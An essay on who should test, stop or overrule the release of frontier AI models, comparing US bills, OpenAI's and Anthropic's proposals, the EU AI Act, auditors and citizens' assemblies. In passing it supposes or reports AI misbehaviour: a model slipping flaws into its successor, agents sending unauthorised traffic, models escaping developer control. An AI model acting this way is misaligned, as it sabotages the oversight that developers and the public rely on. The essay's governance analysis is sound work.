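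Whether a company can undo a mistake depends on what it has done with its model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, much as a drug company can stop selling a medicine. But a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the internal numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run it. Stolen weights are just as hard to get back. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the research it has already done. If it slipped a flaw into its successor while helping to train it, the successor may still have that flaw after the original is withdrawn.

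AI safety organizations are weakest on financial independence. A central bank can raise interest rates against a president's wishes and still pay its staff, but METR relies on donors and CAISI relies on a budget that Congress sets.

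## Can legislators set the limits and leave the findings to experts?

A legislature can decide how much danger it will accept and have experts find out how much there is. This is delegation in Dahl's sense, as long as the legislature can change the terms. For a model that might help criminals attack hospitals, it could work like this:

1. A statute states the aim and the risk threshold. For example, it might forbid a release if the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people is above 1%, and specify that the top of the experts' range counts, not their best estimate.
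2. An expert body tests the model and publishes its estimate, along with the cases it found doubtful.
3. A named authority, such as a minister or regulator, has to block the release if the estimate is above the limit.
4. Courts check that the authority followed the statute. Legislators question everyone involved, and change the limit if they think they set it wrongly.

Alignment researchers would do much of the testing but have no special say in setting the limit. Real proposals are usually much clearer about who tests than about how much risk is acceptable.

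### When should unelected experts have power?

The former central banker Paul Tucker proposed tests for delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). He doesn't think expertise alone is a good enough reason to give someone power, because experts can advise a minister who then decides. The better reason is that politicians would otherwise break a promise the public wants them to keep, as with low inflation. Even then, he would delegate only under certain conditions, which are roughly these:

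- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough for outsiders to see whether the body is meeting it.
- The public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable.
- The body's tools can be expected to work, and experts outside the body can judge how it uses them.
- The body won't have to make big choices about values, or about who gains and who loses.
- Legislators are able to supervise it.

Tucker's main reason for delegating applies well to AI safety, because a government that has promised to stop dangerous models will be tempted to make an exception when a rival country is close behind. The condition about tools is harder to meet, because safety tests can mislead and few people outside the companies and the testing bodies could check an agency's work.

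Tucker had in mind bodies that make binding decisions. An agency that only tests models and reports its findings needs less justification, because someone accountable can still reject its advice.

### A testing agency

The United States and Britain already have government testers, CAISI and UK AISI, but both depend on developers' cooperation because neither can demand access to a model or block its release. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. That made it easy for the commerce secretary to rename it in 2025, and a later one could presumably close it. UK AISI is part of Britain's science ministry and also has no statute of its own, but the British government announced £100 million for its predecessor in 2023, ten times what Congress allowed for CAISI in January 2026.

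OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would make CAISI permanent and give it its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test the models and their safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

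OpenAI also writes that society should decide the pace of AI development through democratic processes. A law could set the pace without an official approving every model, but it would need to specify a level of risk at which a release becomes illegal, and OpenAI doesn't propose one.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examined each provision of the blueprint and concluded that its "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. A developer that ignored CAISI would face bad publicity before the release and perhaps lawsuits after any harm. Khan thinks these pressures could work for most dangers, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

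The deadline rule weakens evaluation most when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can evaluate four models a quarter and companies finish six, two could reach the public without a completed evaluation. If automated research doubled the number of new models to twelve, eight could. Khan would prefer a limited extension, but she sees an advantage in OpenAI's design because it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public. The suspension of Fable 5 shows why a company might want that.

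Khan's most serious objection is about capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that is supposed to supervise it. There is no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, so OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the companies. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. If companies helped choose tests that their models were likely to pass, they could weaken the law without amending it. But CAISI can't simply exclude them, because they employ most of the people who can do this work. Khan suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content.

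CAISI would also have to hire from the companies it tests. An evaluator who expects to return to one of them in two years has a reason to avoid antagonizing it. Khan notes that OpenAI recommends such temporary postings without proposing safeguards, such as barring staff from cases involving a former employer or requiring a waiting period before they take an industry job. Faster hiring would not close the gap in pay. She thinks the problem is manageable because the United States has only about five frontier developers. One well-paid government team could assess all of them, so Congress need not wait for a profession of private assessors to develop.

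Some of the blueprint's most important terms are undefined, including "severe risk", which determines what companies must evaluate and which whistleblowers are protected. Khan compares this to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents but still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Vague wording also gives judges more power. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress leaves "severe risk" undefined, a judge without a legislator's mandate or a tester's knowledge may end up deciding what it means.

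### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act two days after OpenAI's blueprint. The draft would establish CAISI by law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Private firms would assess the large developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. CAISI would license these firms, called independent verification organisations, and could revoke their licences if they lost their independence or used obsolete methods. No official could block a model just because it was dangerous, but federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction if a developer broke the law.

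The draft would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The drafters put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the secretary of commerce block a model. The biggest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section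 Summary* (2026). The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could reach automated research, which the June order against Anthropic barely did.

But the bill leaves the hardest value judgement to the verifier. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the advisers deciding whether to release the hospital model, two verifiers could agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh it. Under Tucker's tests, elected officials should make that judgement. Congress could set the maximum risk itself, or require the verifier to report the probability and let the secretary, who at least answers to an elected president, weigh it against the benefits.

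The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model that slips small flaws into its successors over several months might never pose a danger that anyone could call imminent, even if those flaws eventually led to a catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act's coverage may also become outdated. It would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, below the threshold. The bill would let an official raise the threshold by rule, which would help if the law covered too many harmless models but not if it missed dangerous ones.

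Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could act against a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The reported grounds don't include automated AI research, which Amodei had also listed in June among the risks that should allow the government to block a model.

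| Proposal | Who would examine the model or its developer | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with outside auditors and assessors | Nobody except the developer |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers | A court, if the developer had broken the law |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licensed private verifiers | The secretary of commerce, for a limited time |
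| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

None of these proposals lets alignment researchers stop a model, though under the FRONTIER Act a verifier could start that process by referring the model to the secretary.

The FRONTIER Act also doesn't give its experts much protection from politicians. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules, licenses the verifiers and receives incident reports. A president who wanted a model released could pressure either official. In August 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau reported weak job growth, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

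No law can fully protect experts from being dismissed, but a law can make dismissing them less useful. If testers must publish their finding before the secretary acts on it, the public will already know the result when the president dismisses them. A fixed term of several years would also help, if the courts allowed it. Private verifiers have some protection because the president doesn't employ them, although their licences depend on someone he can influence.

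As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of this. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. Instead, according to Lau and colleagues, on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten version that Obernolte had not agreed to. In January, Democrats take over the committee in charge of the bill, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to chair it. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their supporters have to reintroduce them.

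Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. Khan had warned of this danger in OpenAI's plan. Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests and standards meant to replace it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

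On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It too would let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), proposed by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would go further. It would require independent tests before anyone used or deployed a dangerous system, and it would ban the most dangerous ones.

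A strong law would probably have to survive a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it would need, but that the 67 needed to override a veto would be much harder to find. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would need 11 Republicans. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed at a December panel about what Congress should do, but none was confident it would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

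### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already divides these tasks. It gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

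The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. A scientific panel advises the office. The Commission chooses its members for their technical knowledge, and they must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert" explaining why.

After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts to help, including panel members, and demand access to the model and its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover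 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

An alignment researcher on the panel has more formal influence than one who writes an open letter, because an alert gives the Commission grounds to open an investigation. But she can't block a model, and the Commission doesn't have to act on her alert.

Leaving the final decision to the Commission makes sense under Tucker's tests, because "systemic risk" is too broad for scientists to apply without making value judgements. Unlike a central bank, the Commission is not insulated from politics. It also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so it may have reasons to go easy on an American company. It is politically accountable, though indirectly, because national governments nominate its members and the elected European Parliament approves them and can dismiss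 them all by a two-thirds vote.

The Act deals with outdated thresholds better than the FRONTIER Act does. The Commission can change the number of operations that sets the threshold without a new statute, unless the Parliament or the member governments object. The expert panel also helps keep the law up to date, because it can alert the AI Office to a model below the threshold that seems just as capable as those above it.

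The Act is weaker on research inside companies. Its duties depend on a developer putting a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before then. A company in California that kept a model in-house to build the next one might therefore avoid most of these duties.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. The four months since then are too short to show whether the Commission would withdraw a popular American model because European scientists were worried about it.

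### Private auditors

Several American states want private firms to check on AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

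These laws would let states use technical expertise without employing their own testers. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave the most technical work to Washington because federal experts have better resources and access to classified information. That argument holds for testing whether a model can help build weapons, but a state doesn't need classified information to find out whether a company follows its own safety rules.

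Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, which would be a serious loss in a market with about five large clients. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before Enron's accounting fraud came to light in 2001. In 2000, it earned about $25 million from the audit and another $27 million from Enron for other work. Utah's legislators are trying to work out how to avoid such conflicts of interest, according to Keith.

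There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with several hundred polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for one kind of air pollution. The true figure was 59%. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

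A state could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because competent testers can disagree about what a transcript shows. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, has a point when he says legislators first need to decide what an AI audit would measure.

Many of the proposed audits would only check whether a company complied with its own framework. A company that followed a framework allowing a 5% chance of catastrophe would pass. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because auditors would check compliance but not whether the public report was complete or its redactions justified. The Great American AI Act draft would have gone further by requiring verifiers to judge whether the framework itself was adequate. It would also have protected them from lawsuits over harm caused by models they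 had audited, which might attract more firms to the work but would give them less reason to be careful.

A bad audit doesn't by itself take a model off the market. It may give an attorney general evidence of a violation, but releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily a violation. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from a group of advisers that included Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment. They proposed that the state set safety standards for all companies, require independent testing throughout development, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. These recommendations would still need the legislature's support, and powers this large should require it.

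### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year might miss several generations of models. In September 2026, Anthropic promised permanent outside evaluators, who could follow the work as it happened. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the promise.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed making such evaluators a legal requirement. He also suggested a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, and said Anthropic had already taken many of the steps he recommended, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Together, the two measures would let evaluators examine a model before it affected the next one, which none of the yearly audits would guarantee.

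It is harder to judge what the companies have done to keep their September promises. METR's investigation at Anthropic was temporary, and the company's redactions limited what the public could learn. Permanent evaluators would need a right to publish their findings, or at least to give officials an unredacted version. Otherwise the public would have to trust evaluators whose access the company could end.

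*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes government-backed examiners instead, modelled on those who supervise large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to monitor weapons production. Federal agencies would also publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous germs. The scale would give examiners a more definite standard to enforce than a company's own framework.

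People who work in a company every day may come to see things as its staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant, limits this risk by reassigning them after at most seven years. AI evaluators would probably need to rotate much sooner, because a company's models and methods can change completely in one year. But there are few people to replace them, and each new evaluator would need weeks to learn how the company works.

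Giving examiners access also achieves little if nobody acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed's review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

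## Who should be able to stop or overrule a decision?

A supervisor who finds a problem and can't make anyone fix it achieves little. A law on frontier models therefore has to say who can stop a model and who can overrule that person. Suppose alignment researchers have tested a new model and a minister enforces the law. The law could let either the researchers or the minister decide alone whether to release the model, or it could require both to agree. It could also have the researchers advise the minister, who could overrule them if she published her reasons.

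### Four rules compared

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured how often experts or officials misjudge frontier models. Experts approve 20% of dangerous systems and block 10% of safe ones. Officials find the evidence harder to read, so they approve 40% of dangerous systems and block 30% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
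| Experts decide alone | 20% | 10% |
| Officials decide alone | 40% | 30% |
| Either may block, with independent errors | 8% | 37% |
| Either may block, and officials err whenever experts do | 20% | 30% |
| Experts advise, and officials act on a quarter of their disagreements (independent errors) | 25% | 15% |

If the two groups' errors are independent, officials catch 60% of the dangerous systems that experts miss, so 8% of dangerous systems get through instead of 20%. But a safe system must satisfy both groups, which happens 90% × 70% = 63% of the time, so the rule blocks 37% of safe systems. If officials err whenever experts do, 20% of dangerous systems still get through, and the rule blocks more safe systems than experts would alone.

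When officials can overrule experts' advice, the result depends on how often they do it. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous systems, experts wrongly approve 20 and rightly block 80. Officials would like to stop 12 of the approved systems and release 32 of the blocked ones. If having to publish their reasons deters officials from acting on three-quarters of these disagreements, they stop 3 systems and release 8, so 25 get through, compared with 20 if experts decided alone. Publishing reasons is more useful if it mainly deters bad decisions. If officials went ahead with 6 of the 12 stops and only 4 of the 32 releases, 18 systems would get through.

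Requiring both groups to approve is the safest rule here if their errors are independent, but it is expensive. Compared with experts alone, it stops 12 more of every 100 dangerous systems and blocks 27 more of every 100 safe ones. Let d be the share of systems that are dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and C the cost of blocking a safe one. The double requirement is worth its price if 12dL is greater than 27(1 − d)C, or equivalently:

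L/C > 2.25 × (1 − d)/d

If one system in 100 is dangerous, a wrong release has to be about 223 times as bad as a wrong block. If one in ten is dangerous, it only has to be about 20 times as bad. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might easily meet either threshold, especially if a wrong block means only a few weeks' delay, but a small upgrade to a coding assistant probably wouldn't.

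No ratio justifies the double requirement if officials repeat the experts' mistakes, and a minister who relies on the experts' summary probably will. Her veto is more useful if she has evidence they didn't use, such as results from another test team or hospitals' estimates of how they would cope with an attack. The example also depends on everyone agreeing which systems are dangerous. If the minister and the experts disagree about how much risk to accept, overruling them isn't necessarily a mistake.

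### How an emergency stop could work

A model that is breaking into other companies' computers can't be left running while two groups exchange memos. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that an independent supervisor should be able to impose a short emergency stop, which only a separate independent body could extend. The company would have a fast right of appeal. Anyone who overrode a decision would have to publish their name and reasons. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions like these, so they have an interest in the idea.)

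They leave the details for later, but a statute could fill them in as follows. The deadlines here are only illustrative. The director of the government's testing agency, or a named deputy, can order a company to stop using a model, including for its own research. Whoever issues the order signs a short statement of what the testers saw, what harm they fear and which uses the order covers. The order lapses after seven days unless a panel of specialists who had no part in it decides to extend it. The panel hears from both the agency and the company and decides by the fifth day. The company can also ask a judge to check whether the official who issued the order had the evidence and legal power they claimed.

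Naming one official lets legislators know whom to question afterwards. The written statement lets the company fix the fault or show that the agency misread the evidence. By contrast, Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had led to the suspension of Fable 5. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest always disclosing that a record exists, even when its content is secret, so the public would at least know who had stopped what.

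The short expiry lets the director act on incomplete evidence, because a mistake sets the company back only a week. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would allow 45 days on a preliminary finding. The law would also need to stop her from reissuing the same order every week. But if a panel can't agree by the seventh day, the model would go back to work even though nobody had found it safe. A single automatic one-week extension would be a reasonable compromise.

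Someone also has to notice the emergency. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel's account that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. The person who notices first may be junior. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could let any researcher pause a training run for a few hours while a senior colleague looked at the evidence.

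Officials with the power to stop something may still not use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act and that others review those decisions. They also propose that companies be required to test their stop mechanisms in front of outside observers, because an untested mechanism may not work.

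### Should it be harder to order a release than a stop?

Suppose officials in the invented example could overrule experts to stop a system but not to release one. If they still acted on a quarter of their disagreements, 17% of dangerous systems would get through instead of 25%, and the share of safe systems blocked would rise only from 15% to about 17%. If one system in 100 is dangerous, taking away officials' power to release is worthwhile when a wrong release is at least 22 times as bad as a wrong block. Requiring both groups to approve every system is worthwhile only when a wrong release is at least 223 times as bad.

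A mistaken stop is also usually easier to undo than a mistaken release. An agency can lift a stop the next morning, but nobody can recall published or stolen weights. This, and the earlier point that a release exposes people to a danger they haven't agreed to, make a good case for holding releases to a higher bar than stops.

Releases against the experts' advice shouldn't be banned completely, because officials may know things that the experts don't. A minister might learn that criminals are about to attack hospitals, and that a model the testers consider risky could protect those hospitals. She could give twenty hospitals supervised access, which she could end at any time, and publish her reasons. Publishing the model's weights should be much harder. The law could require that the experts' finding be published first, that a second senior official sign the order, and that the legislature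 have time to reject it before it takes effect. The US Air Force similarly forbids anyone to act alone with nuclear weapons.

Sweden has a milder arrangement for legislation. Before parliament votes on a bill, a council of senior judges says publicly whether it is legally sound. The judges can't stop the bill, but a government that ignores them has to do so in the open. AI testers could have the same role where mistakes are easy to reverse.

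Stops need safeguards too, since officials could use them to punish a company they dislike. But a stop ordered in bad faith does limited damage if it lapses within a week, while a bad-faith decision to release a model, or to let a company keep using a dangerous one for research, may do permanent damage.

### What could citizens decide directly?

A citizens' assembly can represent the public, as elected officials do. Organisers choose its members by lot to reflect the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) rates such arrangements by how much power they transfer from a company or government that would otherwise decide alone.

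| Democracy Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the company or government decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision |
| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the company or government changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition is met, and makes a binding decision |
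| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

Most of what AI companies have tried is at L1. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and assess principles for a model. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and used one of the principles in a model it released. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the experimental model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with advice from some outside experts and from Claude itself.

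OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of consulting the public. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company could have done with its reach. Meta held two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed issues such as how open a chatbot should be with its users. None of these exercises gave participants power over a training run or a release.

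Meta lets an outside body, its Oversight Board, make binding decisions about individual social media posts. Ovadya and colleagues place these decisions at L4. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on general policy isn't binding.

Governments mostly use citizens' assemblies as advisers, too. About 150 randomly chosen EU citizens took part in a three-month panel on democracy that also discussed AI. The European Commission said their 23 recommendations would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Micah Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, notes a common complaint that nobody can trace what became of citizens' recommendations.

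Three months is too long for an emergency, so it matters which questions an assembly is given. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it should bear. They could also set limits on emergency powers in advance and later judge whether officials kept to them. The essay argues that specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because that work needs speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. That seems right when a model is misbehaving now, but the Cambridge citizens' board suggests that laypeople can also assess technical evidence if they have several months.

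Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release.

Polls can't set such a threshold. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Those answers don't show how much risk people would accept for better hospital software. An assembly could hear from patients, security specialists and testers, then choose between a limit of 1% and one of 0.1%. But voters can't remove its members, so the legislature should still make the final decision. To keep the assembly's proposal from being forgotten, the law could require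 legislators to vote on it within three months and explain in writing if they reject it.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving citizens more direct power through government purchasing. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A company could ignore all three, but would lose access to federal contracts that required one of them. This might influence companies without a new criminal law or licence. However, experts from government and industry would compile the training material, which gives companies a chance to shape the council's views before it meets. A model could also nominally follow an excellent constitution and still be dangerous.

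To consult a global public, Landemore would start with the companies' chatbots, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a global one, which could replace the earlier results. She doesn't expect the outcome to be binding like a treaty, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can ignore with some harm to their reputation.

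She acknowledges this plan's weaknesses. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and *The Economist* found that models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. Micah Weinberg warns that automated summaries also tend to drop unusual opinions and exaggerate agreement. A company would have a conflict of interest if its model summarised public opinion on how much power the company should have. Independent researchers would at least need to read a random sample of the original answers.

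### Sharing control within a country

*Who Can Say No?* would spread control beyond a minister and a panel of experts. Governments can attach conditions to the models they buy, investors can withhold money, and hospitals and banks can refuse to use a system until they know who can stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a team of supervisors inside each frontier company, paid from a common fund rather than by the company they supervise. An unresolved concern would go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

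These supervisors could stop certain actions, unlike the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. The published list of these actions would include starting a training run above a given amount of compute, releasing a model above a given level of capability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. As of October, the researchers had found no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop any of its actions.

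For automated research, the researchers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company builds a model in ten weeks and the check takes fourteen. If it starts on the next model immediately, it will finish that one before it knows what was wrong with some of the earlier work it relied on. The researchers call such a backlog "review debt". A slow check doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and a quick one can miss problems. They therefore want companies to say in advance which checks must be complete before the next step, and to let an outsider verify that those checks are complete.

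Companies could publish these figures immediately, and a contract could later give supervisors their power to stop work. The contract would take effect only when enough companies had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The paper illustrates its case with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, but acknowledges that they don't show the same arrangements would work for AI.

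### Sharing control among countries

If one country stops, others can still continue. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares this problem to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best if everyone goes for the stag, but will settle for a hare if he doesn't trust the others.

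Whether a country should slow down depends on how much it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown by both the United States and China is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If one country thinks the other will slow down with probability p, it can expect 10p from slowing down, so it should slow down if p is above 40%. Inspections could raise p above that level. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to let each other inspect missile sites, although they trusted each other very little.

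But suppose that racing while the other country slows down is worth 15, because the winner would dominate the loser. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so reassurance alone won't persuade either country to slow down. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" sounds closer to this belief. After Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Governments that think this way would slow down only if they were reassured and also stood to lose something by racing.

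Access to chips is the most obvious thing they could lose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. It would check whether each country properly regulated frontier training, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this control is feasible because many of the steps in making those chips can each be carried out by only one to three companies. But withholding chips would matter less if automated research found ways to train models with much less compute. China could also see an agreement run mainly by America's allies as another export control.

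Belfield also outlines a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. Several governments would share control, so it would be harder than in a national project for one leader to release a model or keep it for himself. The project would still concentrate a lot of power, and China would not be part of it at first. He expects such institutions to take years or decades, which is far too slow if automated research accelerates soon.

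Smaller steps may be quicker. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) suggests starting with voluntary promises and independent evaluation, then moving towards binding rules enforced by an international body. It points out that the United States and China agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. That agreement covered one narrow danger that both governments recognised, and an agreement to stop models from escaping their developers' control could start the same way. Landemore and Tang add that rivals won't trust evaluators the companies hire, and hope that a global citizens' assembly could be independent of companies and governments. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), Patel and Wilson reported that such an assembly was being set up, though it would begin with climate change.

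### Deadlock and evasion

The more people who can block a decision, the less gets approved. If any one of five bodies could stop a release, and each independently blocked 10% of safe systems by mistake, 41% of safe systems would not be released. Companies would lobby to abolish these vetoes, and would probably succeed.

Control can also be shared by majority vote, without giving everyone a veto. Suppose three independent test teams each had the error rates of the experts in the invented example, and a release needed approval from two of them. They would wrongly approve about 10% of dangerous systems and wrongly block about 3% of safe ones, both lower than the rates for one team deciding alone. The improvement would be smaller if the teams shared data, training and assumptions. Even so, adding another good test team may be more useful than adding another official with a veto.

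The law also has to specify what happens if nobody decides in time. If a company may release its model by default, it gains from overwhelming its reviewers with documents. If it must wait, the reviewers can block the release by doing nothing. Waiting is the better default for releases that nobody can reverse, provided a judge can order the reviewers to decide. For a small upgrade, the company could go ahead after a fixed period.

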